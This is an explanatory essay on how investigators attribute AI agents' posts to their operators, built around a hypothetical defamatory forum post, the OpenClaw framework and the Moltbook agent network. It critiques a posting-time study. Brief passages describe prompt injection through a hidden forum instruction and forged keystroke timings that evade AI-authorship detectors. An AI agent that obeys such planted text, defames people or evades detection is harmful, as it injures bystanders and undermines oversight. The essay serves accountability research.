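# Who controls an AI agent: evidence from how it is run and evidence from what it produces

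## What it means to control an AI agent, and what can count as evidence

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act through tools over many steps. Agents answer mail, browse websites, write and run code, and post on social networks under their own accounts. A person or organisation sets up each agent, but the people it affects often cannot find out who. Attribution means linking an observed action to the operator, instruction or AI system that produced it. Investigators have long faced the same task with anonymous human users, but agents make it harder because the person who runs an agent may not have asked for what it did, or even known about it.

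Suppose an account named tallow_9 falsely claims on a public forum that Mara, who owns a bicycle repair shop, sells stolen frames. Mara sees only the account name, the text and the time. An AI agent wrote the post. Its operator, the person or organisation that set it up, installed an agent framework on a rented server. This software schedules the language model, stores its memory and runs its tools. When a timer starts the agent, the framework gathers the operator's configuration files, notes from earlier sessions and the forum's latest threads, and sends them to the model. A separate company, the model vendor, hosts the model on its own computers and bills its use to an account. The model returns a draft and a request to use the posting tool, and the framework posts the accusation using the forum account's key.

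Every step leaves a record, but the records lie in different hands.

| Who | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Mara, the affected party | The account name, the text, the time | Anything behind the account |
| The forum | The account's registration details, its network traffic, all its posts | The prompts and the model calls |
| The model vendor | Each prompt and reply, with its time, session and paying account | What the agent did with a reply, or what the framework altered before it sent a prompt |
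| The operator | Configuration, memory, session history and keys | The vendor's internal log |

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call the resulting problem an observability gap. The victim knows what happened but can't link it to an account, while the vendor has the account but doesn't know which of its millions of model calls led to the event. During the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the company's staff were reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source was identified only when the two investigations were connected.

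### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Much of the research on attribution concerns one website and one open-source agent framework, OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026 (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026, *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*). An operator runs it on their own machine and talks to it through ordinary chat apps. According to OpenClaw's documentation, session history, memory and configuration stay on that machine, while model vendors and chat services see whatever the machine sends them. An operator can also run the model locally, in which case no vendor holds the prompts and the third row of the table is empty.

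An OpenClaw agent's plain text files include SOUL.md, which describes its personality, MEMORY.md, which holds long-term notes, and HEARTBEAT.md, which holds a checklist of tasks. HEARTBEAT.md is named after the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals to look for things to do. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives the default interval as 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. A newer page, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, replaces the separate heartbeat feature with an ordinary scheduled job, which also runs every 30 minutes by default. The studies of early 2026 describe the older version.

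Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site for agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. People may read it, but its rules don't allow them to post. Meta agreed to buy it that March, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*. An OpenClaw agent joins by installing a small file with instructions to add Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist. From then on, the agent regularly fetches further steps from Moltbook's server and follows them. A human vouches for the agent by email and with a post on X. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, put the interval between visits at 30 minutes, while Weidener and colleagues put it at about four hours. Moltbook changed its instructions six times in the forty days that *Form Without Function* covers, which may explain the difference.

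Moltbook attracts researchers because those forty days yielded 1.3 million public posts from some 120,000 authors. All of these authors were nominally agents, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that an exposed database let people post directly as any agent on Moltbook.

### Three questions under one word

Mara wants to know who did this, and she could mean any of three things. Which person or organisation runs tallow_9? Did a person tell the agent to make this accusation, or did the agent decide to make it during its own run? Which model, running in which framework, produced the words?

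Researchers use "attribution" for all of these. Chocron and colleagues define agent attribution as determining, from an observed interaction, the operator who deployed the agent, and they present a working method for doing so. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) use "Agent Attribution Problem" for the question of whether a human privately instructed the agent to post what it posted. They argue that nobody can settle this for a single post from the outside. The two papers don't contradict each other, though their abstracts alone might suggest that they do. An investigator can learn whose account paid for tallow_9's model calls and still not know whether the account holder wanted Mara accused.

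The post that Mara found could have come about in several different ways, and its text could be identical in each. In one, a rival dealer runs the agent and typed the accusation into it that morning. This is a human-directed action, because a person instructed the agent to take it at that time. In another, the operator told the agent months ago to look into local traders and publish anything suspicious, and the agent misread a sales listing. Nobody asked for this post, so the action is self-initiated. In a third, the operator wanted only a weekly digest of the forum, but the agent read and obeyed an instruction that a stranger had hidden in one of the threads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A person directed the accusation in this case, but that person has never had access to the agent. In a fourth, somebody stole the forum key and posted by hand, with no agent involved.

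The second story is harder to classify because standing instructions blur the line between directed and self-initiated. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a configuration for a Moltbook agent that grants it full autonomy, tells it to take positions and start conversations, and includes the instruction "Do not wait for human input." A post from that agent is self-initiated in the sense used here. Yet *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, describes such agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors, since a human wrote down what they believe, how they talk and which topics they take up. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi and colleagues treat direction as a continuum, from telling an agent to "be helpful" to dictating the exact text it posts and the hour it posts it. A finding that an agent "acted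 on its own" should therefore always state what its operator had already told it.

Platforms, as well as operators, can give agents standing instructions. Moltbook agents, for example, fetch steps to follow from the site's server. When Moltbook redesigned those steps after 1 March 2026, the daily number of posts halved, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues in *Form Without Function*. An observer who saw a few hundred agents stop posting that week could easily have suspected that they had the same owner.

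Knowing which model an agent uses helps mainly by narrowing the list of vendors to approach. It does little to identify the operator when thousands of operators rent the same model. An agent can also change models. OpenClaw can switch to another vendor's model when a call fails, so tallow_9 may have written Monday's post with one model and Tuesday's with another.

Control, as used here, is a matter of whose machine the agent runs on, whose keys it uses and whose instructions it follows. None of these answers settles who is legally responsible for the harm, which also depends on things like what the operator could have foreseen and which law applies. Chocron and colleagues separate the two questions by defining unintentional harm only by what the operator was trying to do, and leaving open whether the operator is responsible for the deployment. An operator who never wanted Mara accused might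 still be liable to her for directing a carelessly instructed agent at local traders. An operator whose agent was hijacked by a stranger might not be liable, or might be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. The vendor account can also be in the name of a company with forty employees, any of whom could have set up the agent.

### Structural and content evidence

Investigators have two broad kinds of evidence. Structural evidence comes from how an agent is run and constrained: its schedule, logs, credentials, permissions, and the servers and network addresses it uses. Content evidence comes from what the agent writes or makes, such as the style of its posts, its choice of topics and the code it submits. In Mara's case, the forum's login records for tallow_9 are structural evidence, and the odd phrasing in the accusation is content evidence.

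Some evidence is harder to classify. Posting times count as structural, even though an outside observer sees them attached to text, because the scheduler produces them and they would stay the same if every word of the posts changed. Li bases the classification of Moltbook agents on the rhythm of posting rather than on the posts' wording. A SOUL.md file on the operator's disk is also structural, although it is entirely prose, because it constrains the agent and the agent may not have written any of it.

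A habitual opening phrase in code contributions can be evidence both of how an agent is run and of what it produces. Suppose an agent begins every description of a code change with the same heading. A program that compares writing styles will pick up the heading, but a template in the framework may insert it whichever model is writing. One test is to ask whether the heading would disappear if the model or the framework changed. If a new model would remove it, the heading is evidence about the model. If it would survive a new model but disappear with the framework, it comes from the framework rather than the model's writing style. Studies that report high accuracy "from style" should be checked this way.

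Structural evidence also varies in how directly it bears on who controls an agent. OpenClaw's transcripts mark a scheduled heartbeat poll differently from other events that wake the agent, such as a finished background command. Such a record is far more direct evidence of whether a person prompted a particular post than posting times are. But it is stored on the operator's machine, which Mara cannot access.

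### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Suppose that an investigator has a test that compares tallow_9 with agents of known operators and reports "match" or "no match". In trials, the test reported a match in 90 per cent of the cases where the two agents really had the same operator. This is its true-positive rate. It also reported a match in 5 per cent of the cases where they did not, which is its false-positive rate. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

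0.90 / 0.05 = 18

A match is eighteen times as likely if the suspect runs tallow_9 as it is if somebody else does. The chance that the suspect runs it also depends on the base rate, which is the share of candidates who are the right answer before anyone runs the test. The odds after the test equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which here is eighteen. A match therefore doesn't by itself establish a 90 or 95 per cent chance that the suspect is the right one.

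Suppose there are 1,000 equally plausible operators, one of whom runs tallow_9. The odds for any one of them start at 1 to 999, and a match raises them to 18 to 999, a probability of just under 2 per cent. This is because the test flags about 50 of the 999 wrong operators and probably the right one too. Now suppose that Mara can name five people who run agents and bear her a grudge, and that the culprit is certainly among them. The odds for each start at 1 to 4, and a match raises them to 18 to 4, or about 82 per cent. The test is the same in both cases, and most of the rise from 1 to 999 came from ordinary detective work on who had a motive.

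Identifying who controls an agent therefore depends heavily on having the right list of candidates, which is easy to get wrong on Moltbook. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to roughly 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 each, so an investigator who treats every account as a separate suspect starts from the wrong base rate.

A failure to match is also evidence, though often of a different strength from a match. In the example its likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, about 0.1, so "no match" cuts the odds to roughly a tenth. Other evidence is informative only when it is present. If tallow_9 had ever posted its operator's private email address, that would be a strong lead on who runs it, but the absence of such a post means almost nothing, because most agents never make one. Zerhoudi and colleagues, in *Behind the Prompt*, searched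 Moltbook posts for private information such as credentials, locations and operators' identities, and their text patterns flagged 26.8 per cent of posts. They read such leaks as possible signs of human direction and add that the absence of a leak proves nothing. They seem to give leaks too much weight as signs of direction, because an agent that has an address in its memory can leak it whether or not anyone ordered the post. A leak that is excellent evidence of who the operator is may therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 on whether a human directed the post.

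An investigator can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, provided the pieces are independent given the true answer. If two style measures both react to the same template heading, multiplying their ratios counts the same evidence twice. Low correlation between two measures, however, doesn't show that both are useful. Li found no significant association between how regularly agents posted and whether their posts contained promotional or task-completion phrases. Two good measures of different things would give that result, but so would one good measure and one that picks up only noise.

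These calculations need measured rates, and measuring them requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer in a set of test cases. Researchers can create ground truth about who runs an agent by running agents themselves. Ground truth about whether a person directed a given post on a live platform is much harder to get, because the instructions are in private files and chat histories on thousands of operators' machines.

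## What an outside observer cannot tell in principle

An outside observer may never be able to tell from the post alone whether a person told tallow_9 to accuse Mara. In *Behind the Prompt* (March 2026), Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that for any post an agent made on its own initiative, a private instruction from its operator could have produced exactly the same post, if necessary by dictating it word for word. An outsider sees the post but not the instruction, and so cannot tell the two cases apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and have not proved it.

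Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agent's intent as non-identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is non-identifiable when two different values of it would produce every possible observation with the same probability, so more data cannot help tell them apart. For example, if two friends only ever report their combined spending, no number of monthly reports will show how much each of them spent. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that neither more data nor better classifiers can settle who was behind an individual post.

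### Possible does not mean equally likely

The conjecture shows only that every self-initiated post could also have come from an instruction. Strict non-identifiability also requires directed and self-initiated agents to produce each kind of post equally often.

Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 directed posts on Mara's forum accuse a named private person of a crime, and that only 1 in every 1,000 self-initiated posts does. If a fifth of all posts are directed, the odds that a person ordered any given post are 1 to 4. An accusation has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises those odds to 4 to 4, a probability of 50 per cent. This is some evidence that a person ordered the post, but it is far from proof.

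In practice nobody knows these rates, because there is no ground truth to measure them against. An operator who expects an investigation can also push the ratio towards 1 by telling the agent to write as it normally would. This disguise has a limit, because a rival who wants Mara accused of theft still has to get the accusation into the post.

The content of a post can point towards human involvement but can't rule it out, because a person could have ordered any post that an agent might write on its own initiative. Some ordered posts, however, could not plausibly have come from the agent alone. If tallow_9 had quoted the serial number of a frame that Mara bought for cash that morning, and the number appeared nowhere the agent could read, somebody must have supplied it, though that person may not have ordered the post.

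Finally, the conjecture concerns only what outsiders can see. An operator's logs may contain the instruction, and credentials may show who could have sent it. Zerhoudi and colleagues ask whether rules requiring operators to disclose their prompts could partly solve the problem.

### Replies that come too fast

*Behind the Prompt* allows one exception, the latency bound. If an agent replies to a post faster than a person could have read the post, then written and sent an instruction, the agent probably initiated the reply itself.

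Say Mara posts a denial at 14:02:10, and at 14:02:18 the agent tallow_9 mocks a detail in it. An investigator should work out how quickly a person could have caused this reply. Skimming the denial takes perhaps three seconds, typing "mock her" takes two, and the agent needs five more to generate and post its answer. That is ten seconds in total, but the reply came in eight. If these estimates are right, nobody ordered the reply in response to the denial. Had it come at 14:42, the timing alone would not show whether the agent's timer had triggered it or the operator had read the thread and typed an instruction.

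For many agents, the bound will rarely apply. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and needs five seconds to answer can reply in under ten seconds only if the denial appears within the last five seconds before it wakes. About one denial in 360 would fall in that window, even if no person ever prompted the agent. The bound is more useful for agents that a site notifies immediately.

A fast reply also rules out only a fresh instruction. If the operator wrote "whenever Mara replies, ridicule her" in a configuration file last week, an agent that ridicules her within eight seconds is doing what the operator asked. *When Agents Talk* found such standing rules to be ordinary on Moltbook. They can also hold an agent back. One configuration in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* requires an agent called SENTINEL to check that a post is necessary, accurate and safe, and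 not to post if it is uncertain about any of these. SENTINEL's silence may therefore result from its operator's instructions, just as another agent's outburst may.

The investigator should also ask who wrote the post that prompted the reply. Mara wrote the denial herself, so tallow_9's operator could not have known its details in advance. If the operator had controlled both accounts, they could have prepared the reply before the first post appeared.

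### What the Moltbook data add

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 Moltbook agents in about 4,000 communities. They list among their findings that individual posts cannot be classified, but this claim rests on the argument above. The dataset did not include the private instructions behind the posts, so there was no way to check whether a classifier had labelled them correctly.

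Their measurements concern groups of agents. Signals on the platform still separated agents into tiers of quality, and the tiers mattered when they trained a simple click model. Such a model learns from users' choices which items to rank highly, and this one allowed for users' tendency to pick items near the top. When agents with low validation on the platform replaced those with high validation in the training data, the model's AUC fell by 8.5 per cent. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

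Zerhoudi and colleagues also followed mentions of agents' capabilities from one community to another. They estimated a reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the average number of new cases that each case causes, of between 1.26 and 3.53. Anything above 1 means continued spread, and even aggressive intervention in their model did not suppress it. These estimates may overstate the spread between communities, since communities that all reacted to the same news story could show a similar pattern. The researchers leave it to future work to distinguish social spread from agents independently producing the same thing, for instance by removing posts and tracking what happens next.

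A site can use results like these to decide which agents' behaviour to learn from, regardless of who directed the agents, but the results don't help Mara with her one post.

### Who typed and who composed

Research on typing offers a stricter case of non-identifiability, with a proof and data for which the right answers are known. Researchers have proposed recording the rhythm of a person's keystrokes to check that they wrote a text, and *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (Condrey, 2026) examines what such a record can show.

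People type less evenly than simple programs do. A common measure of this unevenness is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between keystrokes divided by their mean. It averaged 0.99 in 13,000 sessions of people writing freely and 0.15 in 5,000 simulated sessions of automated typing. A cut-off of 0.27 separated the two groups without error. Condrey then applied the cut-off to 34 sessions in which people had copied out essays written by a language model. The coefficient again averaged 0.99, and all 34 passed as human, as did all 879 copying sessions in a larger pool. They passed because the rhythm came from the person typing, not from the source of the words.

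Even the finding that a person did the typing depends on trusting the recording. Condrey also tested keystroke timings forged by software, and at least 99.8 per cent of them got past five classifiers.

Condrey's theorem says that, under three assumptions, timing carries no information at all about whether a typist composed a text or copied it:

- The detector sees only the timing of the keystrokes.
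- A given person typing a given text has the same rhythm whether composing or copying.
- The copier types the same characters that genuine composition would have produced.

For a given text and typist, it follows that

P(timing | composed) = P(timing | copied)

The likelihood ratio is therefore always exactly 1. The conjecture about agents lacks a comparable reason to think that the two histories are equally likely to produce what the observer sees.

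The assumption about rhythm is not quite true, because people who are composing stop to think. Condrey uses d, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, to estimate how much these pauses help a detector. If the groups are equally common and each follows a bell curve of the same width, the lowest possible error rate is Φ(−d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An earlier study of people typing fixed phrases found d = 1.28, which gives a minimum error of 26.1 per cent. For the copied essays, d was only 0.14, which gives a minimum of 47.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

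Condrey treats these figures as limits on any detector that uses timing alone. But they come from a single measure, and a classifier that combines several may do better. Records that include edits as well as timing do help. Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, compared 500 essays that crowdworkers composed with 500 copies that crowdworkers typed. Their best classifier, which used 65 measures of pauses, bursts, insertions and deletions, made 3 errors on 300 test essays. Composers went back and inserted 308 characters on average, while copiers inserted 11. Condrey's theorem does not apply to these insertions because it covers only timing. The copiers were also told to reproduce the text exactly, so they had no reason to imitate someone composing.

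Keystroke classifiers perform less well when people paraphrase a text than when they copy it. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. Two classifiers scored between 97 and 99 per cent at telling free typing from the retyping of a set speech, on types of keyboard they had been trained on. On answers that students had paraphrased from a chatbot, they scored about 76 per cent, and a neural network scored 87. Forged keystroke timings also substantially weakened the two simpler classifiers.

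A follow-up paper, *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026), correlates the difficulty of each stretch of text with the pause before it. The correlation is between 0.35 and 0.55 when people compose and below 0.15 when they copy. A classifier that combined a stand-in for this measure with six other features reached an AUC of 0.83 on essays by 4,971 writers, so it would still rank about one in six pairs of positive and negative cases in the wrong order. Condrey says the earlier theorem doesn't apply because the new measure depends on the content of the text, but the theorem already takes the text as given. The new measure can work only because composing and copying differ in rhythm, contrary to the theorem's second assumption.

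Timing evidence is strongest when text arrives faster than anyone could type it. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) simulated writers who paste in nearly a whole document from an AI and then edit it lightly. Their classifier caught these sessions almost perfectly and wrongly flagged only 1 of 1,447 real writing sessions. It was much worse at telling ordinary AI-assisted writing from writing with little or no assistance, and they concede that someone who retyped the AI's text at a natural pace would escape timing-only measures. As with the latency bound, a human pace therefore doesn't settle whether an AI produced the text.

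### One post, many posts and private records

Weak evidence can add up over a long record. Suppose each of thirty posts is 1.2 times as likely to come from an account that a person directs daily as from one that runs unattended. If the posts are independent, they multiply the odds that a person directs the account daily by 1.2 to the power of 30, or about 240. The real gain would be smaller, because posts shaped by the same SOUL.md file are not independent. Evidence can still accumulate, which is why Li could hope to learn something from posting times, which form a pattern only over many posts. If the observations are equally likely from either kind of account, as under Condrey's assumptions, collecting more of them adds no evidence.

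A long record describes an account's habits. Even if tallow_9 plainly runs unattended on most days, its operator may still have typed one instruction on the morning that matters to Mara. To settle that, an investigator needs a private record of the act itself, such as a session transcript. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes using such records to class actions as instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, self-initiated or indeterminate. An investigator may not even be able to tell from public traces which company to ask for these records, as Chocron and colleagues point out about the Hugging Face intrusion.

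## Posting times: the Moltbook study

Mara can gather one kind of structural evidence without anyone's permission, because her forum shows the time of every post. *The Moltbook Illusion*, a February 2026 paper by Ning Li of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, uses post times to try to work out which Moltbook agents were acting on their own and which ones people were prompting. It came out within weeks of the site's launch, after screenshots of agents claiming to be conscious, founding a religion and calling humanity obsolete had spread widely. Li concludes that people were behind most of this behavior.

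### From the heartbeat to a score

Li starts from the heartbeat, the agents' periodic visits to Moltbook, which the site instructed them to make at least four hours apart. An agent that posts on these visits should therefore leave fairly even gaps between its posts. An operator can type an instruction at any moment, which should make the gaps uneven.

For each agent, Li measures the intervals between consecutive posts and discards those shorter than a second as duplicate submissions. Li then calculates the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the remaining intervals, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Condrey applied the same measure to keystrokes. Dividing by the mean puts agents with different schedules on one scale. Li leaves out comments because they are often reactions, and an agent can reply as soon as another agent mentions it, whatever its heartbeat.

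Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, one above 1.0 as human-influenced, and anything between as ambiguous. Posts that arrive at random times have a CoV of about 1.0 over a long record, so a higher CoV means that posts come in bursts. Li took both cut-offs from statistical convention, not from agents with a known history.

Suppose tallow_9 posts at 08:00, 12:00, 16:00, 20:00 and midnight. Its CoV is zero. Now suppose its operator types in the accusation against Mara, and the agent posts it at 14:00. The intervals become 4, 2, 2, 4 and 4 hours, with a mean of 3.2 hours and a standard deviation of just under one hour, so the CoV is about 0.31. The agent still counts as autonomous, although a person ordered the only post that Mara cares about. (This worked example and those below are not Li's. They divide by the number of intervals when computing the standard deviation. The other common formula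 divides by one less and gives slightly higher scores.)

### Two versions with different results

Li wrote a first version with data up to 5 February, then an extended version with data up to 10 February and a higher minimum number of posts.

| | First version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Agents | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Fewest posts needed for a score | 3 | 5 |
| Agents with a score | 7,807 | 9,838 |
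| Autonomous (CoV below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Ambiguous (0.5 to 1.0) | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced (above 1.0) | 36.9% | 54.8% |

In the extended version, 82 per cent of agents posted fewer than five times and so have no score. Li warns that these agents may differ systematically from the rest. An operator who wanted to attack Mara could avoid classification by registering a new account and posting no more than four times.

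The share of human-influenced agents rose by about 18 percentage points between the versions, and the five extra days of data explain almost none of the increase. According to Li, the longer window lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 points, because some agents that had looked regular turned out not to be, and newly arrived agents raised it by 4.6. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from changes in method, chiefly the higher minimum number of posts. With a minimum of three posts, 2,069 agents counted as autonomous in the first ten days of data. Li's later count for the initial period is 629.

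Chance can produce a low score when there are so few intervals. An agent that posts three times at random moments has only two intervals, and their CoV will be below 0.5 between 35 and 50 per cent of the time, depending on the formula for the standard deviation. With five posts, the figure is between 13 and 20 per cent. Some of Li's autonomous agents had far longer records, for which chance is a poor explanation, but many of those with short records could have been classified as autonomous by chance.

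Short records also limit how high the CoV can go. An agent with exactly five posts cannot score above 2.0, Li's most irregular category, however erratically it posts. A long record is more likely to include one very long gap. The CoV therefore depends partly on how much an agent has posted, which is unrelated to who told it to post.

One of Li's findings reversed when the labels and the data changed. In the first version, discussions started by autonomous agents drew an average of 24.8 comments, compared with 21.8 for those started by human-influenced agents, and Li suggested that agents might prefer content from other autonomous agents. In the extended version, discussions started by human-influenced agents averaged 24.3 comments, compared with 14.7 for those started by autonomous agents, and Li suggests that people write posts designed to get replies.

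Li also argues that the scores cluster at both ends of the range, and concludes that there are two distinct kinds of agent. The shares in the table don't obviously support this. When the different widths of Li's categories are taken into account, scores are most concentrated between 0.5 and 1.0 in both versions, though broad categories could hide smaller peaks.

### How an unattended agent can fail the test

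A heartbeat makes an agent check the site, but the agent then decides whether to post. Suppose it posts at each heartbeat with probability p, independently of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Dividing the second by the first gives

CoV = √(1 − p)

The length of the heartbeat doesn't affect the score. An agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three in four heartbeats (p > 0.75). An agent that posts at half of them scores about 0.71, which is ambiguous, even if no human intervenes. Random skipping alone doesn't push the long-run score above 1.0, so it can't explain why so many agents landed in the human-influenced group.

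A change of schedule can make an agent look human-influenced when it is only following instructions. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the interval between visits changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's extended data. This would account for the conflicting figures mentioned earlier. An agent that posted at every heartbeat for four days on the old schedule and four days on the new one would have 24 intervals of four hours and 192 of half an hour, giving a CoV of about 1.24. Li's scheme would label that agent human-influenced.

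Outages do the same. Moltbook went offline for about two days in early February. An agent with nine gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours has a mean interval of 8.4 hours and a standard deviation of 13.2, which gives a CoV of about 1.57. For k ordinary gaps of four hours and a single gap of 48, the formula is

CoV = 11√k / (k + 12)

This stays above 1.0 for every k from 2 to 95. Fourteen days leave room for only 72 ordinary gaps, which gives a score of 1.11. So even an agent that posted every four hours throughout Li's study, except during the outage, would count as human-influenced. The only filter Li's methods section describes is for intervals shorter than a second. Li published the analysis code, so other researchers could remove the outage and recalculate every score.

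Many of the regular posters also seem to have posted too often for a four-hour schedule. Li found that autonomous agents made a median of 11.3 posts a day, against 5.0 for human-influenced ones, and takes this as a sign of automated scheduling. But if an agent makes one post per visit, waking every four hours allows at most six posts a day, so at least half of the autonomous agents must have followed another schedule. Some may have switched to the 30-minute schedule. Others may have run on scripts that their owners wrote to publish particular material, so regular timing is a doubtful sign that nobody was directing them.

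Zerhoudi and colleagues took a high CoV as a sign of automation, whereas Li took it as a sign of human influence. Zerhoudi's team looked at the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of their data in March, and classed 99 of them as irregular. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions with a median of 0.012 seconds between them, which is faster than any person can type. Software that acts in rapid batches has a high CoV because of the long pauses between batches. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because Zerhoudi's team included comments and kept intervals shorter than a second. But Li's method will class a program that posts in bursts as human-influenced whenever the bursts are slow enough to pass the one-second filter.

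### The shutdown as a test

Li has no list of agents known to be unattended or prompted by hand, and relies mainly on the outage to validate the method. Moltbook went offline after researchers found its database open to the public, and it reset every agent's access key before coming back. Li reasons that if the CoV separates two kinds of agent, they should return at different rates. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent were classed as human-influenced, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li puts the probability of such a difference arising by chance at less than 10⁻¹¹⁷.

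The 36.9 per cent comes from the first version, where it is 2,877 of 7,807 agents. Li repeated the comparison in the extended version with the same figures and test statistic, although the overall share there is 54.8 per cent. Using that share would reduce the difference from about 51 percentage points to 33. This correction is rough, because Li would also have to recalculate the 87.7 per cent under the new rules.

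Updating the figures wouldn't fix the more basic problem that the outage could produce Li's result even if no human had prompted any posts. An agent that posted both before the shutdown and soon after the restart has a gap in its record from the outage, and that gap alone can raise a regular agent's score above 1.0. An agent that posted only before the shutdown, or only after the restart, has no such gap. If most of the early returners were established agents, many of them would score as human-influenced simply because they had come back. The overall group would score lower because it includes many agents without this gap.

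Li also gives incompatible accounts of what the reset did. In the introduction, Li writes that all agents had to re-authenticate, and that low-CoV agents came back late because their operators first had to notice the outage. In the results section, Li writes that heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did, and uses this to explain why the autonomous share rose from a low of 9.2 per cent between 30 January and 2 February to 47.9 per cent between 3 and 6 February. Human-influenced agents should return first if the introduction is right, and autonomous agents should if the results section is. The shutdown did not test the method if either outcome would have confirmed it.

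The introduction's account is more plausible, since an agent needs a working key to post, regardless of what triggers it. In that case, an early return shows that an operator was paying attention when the site came back. That operator could have replaced the key and then left the agent to run on its heartbeat for a week.

Even the dates of the outage are uncertain. Li says it lasted about 44 hours, but the methods section gives it as 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours. Elsewhere, Li says the site went down on 1 February. A start at 17:35 that day would give almost exactly 44 hours, so the methods section may have the wrong date. If so, Li's comparisons of posts before and after the outage omit the last day before it began. Neither start date fits easily with the 101 comments Li counts on 2 February from four especially busy accounts, or with the surge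 in activity that Zerhoudi and colleagues found around 1 and 2 February.

Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure and relying heavily on AI tools for data collection, statistics and charts, and warns that errors may remain.

### Six themes and their first posters

Li also used the scores to investigate where Moltbook's most famous ideas came from. For each of six themes, Li found the earliest post or comment containing a related keyword and looked up its author's CoV. Li then compared how common the theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

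| Theme | First poster's CoV | Share before and after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Above 1.0 | 10.2% to 4.0% | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Above 1.0 | 0.51% to 0.18% | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Above 1.0 | Fell 2.48-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | 0.881 | 0.43% to 0.06% | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | No score | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by the platform |
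| Secret languages | No score | 0.75% to 0.48% | Mixed |

Li emphasises that none of the six came from a clearly autonomous agent. This could easily be chance, because only four of the first posters have a score, and in the extended version 84.7 per cent of scored agents fall outside the autonomous group. The probability that four scored agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones is 0.847⁴, or about 51 per cent.

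The keywords are also broad, including "existence", "obsolete" and "crypto", so the first agent to use one may not have started the theme. The post that Li identifies as the origin of the consciousness theme discusses error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it too sophisticated for "an untrained system" and suggests that a human carefully composed it, but the agents ran on trained language models, which can easily write such a post.

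The falls after the restart are weak evidence too. Li argues that themes which depended on people faded when people had to reconnect their agents. Yet "my human" fell almost fourfold, more than any theme except hostility to humans, and Li attributes that fall to a disruption of the site's own suggestions. Moltbook's instructions had invited agents to share something they had helped their human with. Hostility to humans may also have been a fashion that faded by itself. It had fallen about threefold in the paper's first version, which ends two days after the restart, and more than sevenfold with five more days of data. If the restart had caused the drop, the theme should have recovered, or at least levelled off, as operators reconnected, but it kept declining.

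Li also changed the verdict on hostility to humans, first calling the theme mixed because its first poster had an intermediate score. In the extended version, Li classified it as human-seeded under a new rule, which applies that label to any theme whose share fell by more than half after the restart.

Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blog post written after the site's first weekend, reports that the human whose agent founded the religion Crustafarianism said it happened "while I slept". There is reason to doubt this, because it makes a better story, and the blogger suspects that people helped to keep the religion going. But Li's evidence can't refute it. The founding agent's CoV was above 2.0 in the first version, which means that its posts came in bursts over several days, but this doesn't show whether anyone was awake when the agent wrote the founding post.

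### Where timing and text disagree

In the first version, Li supported the timing scores with evidence from the posts. A language model had rated each post for signs of human influence, such as promotion or language suggesting a completed task. The average rating was 0.057 for agents with the most regular posting times and 0.118 for those with the most irregular. Irregular agents were also more likely to have an owner with no followers on X. Li argued that if timing reflected only random variation, "we would expect no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles."

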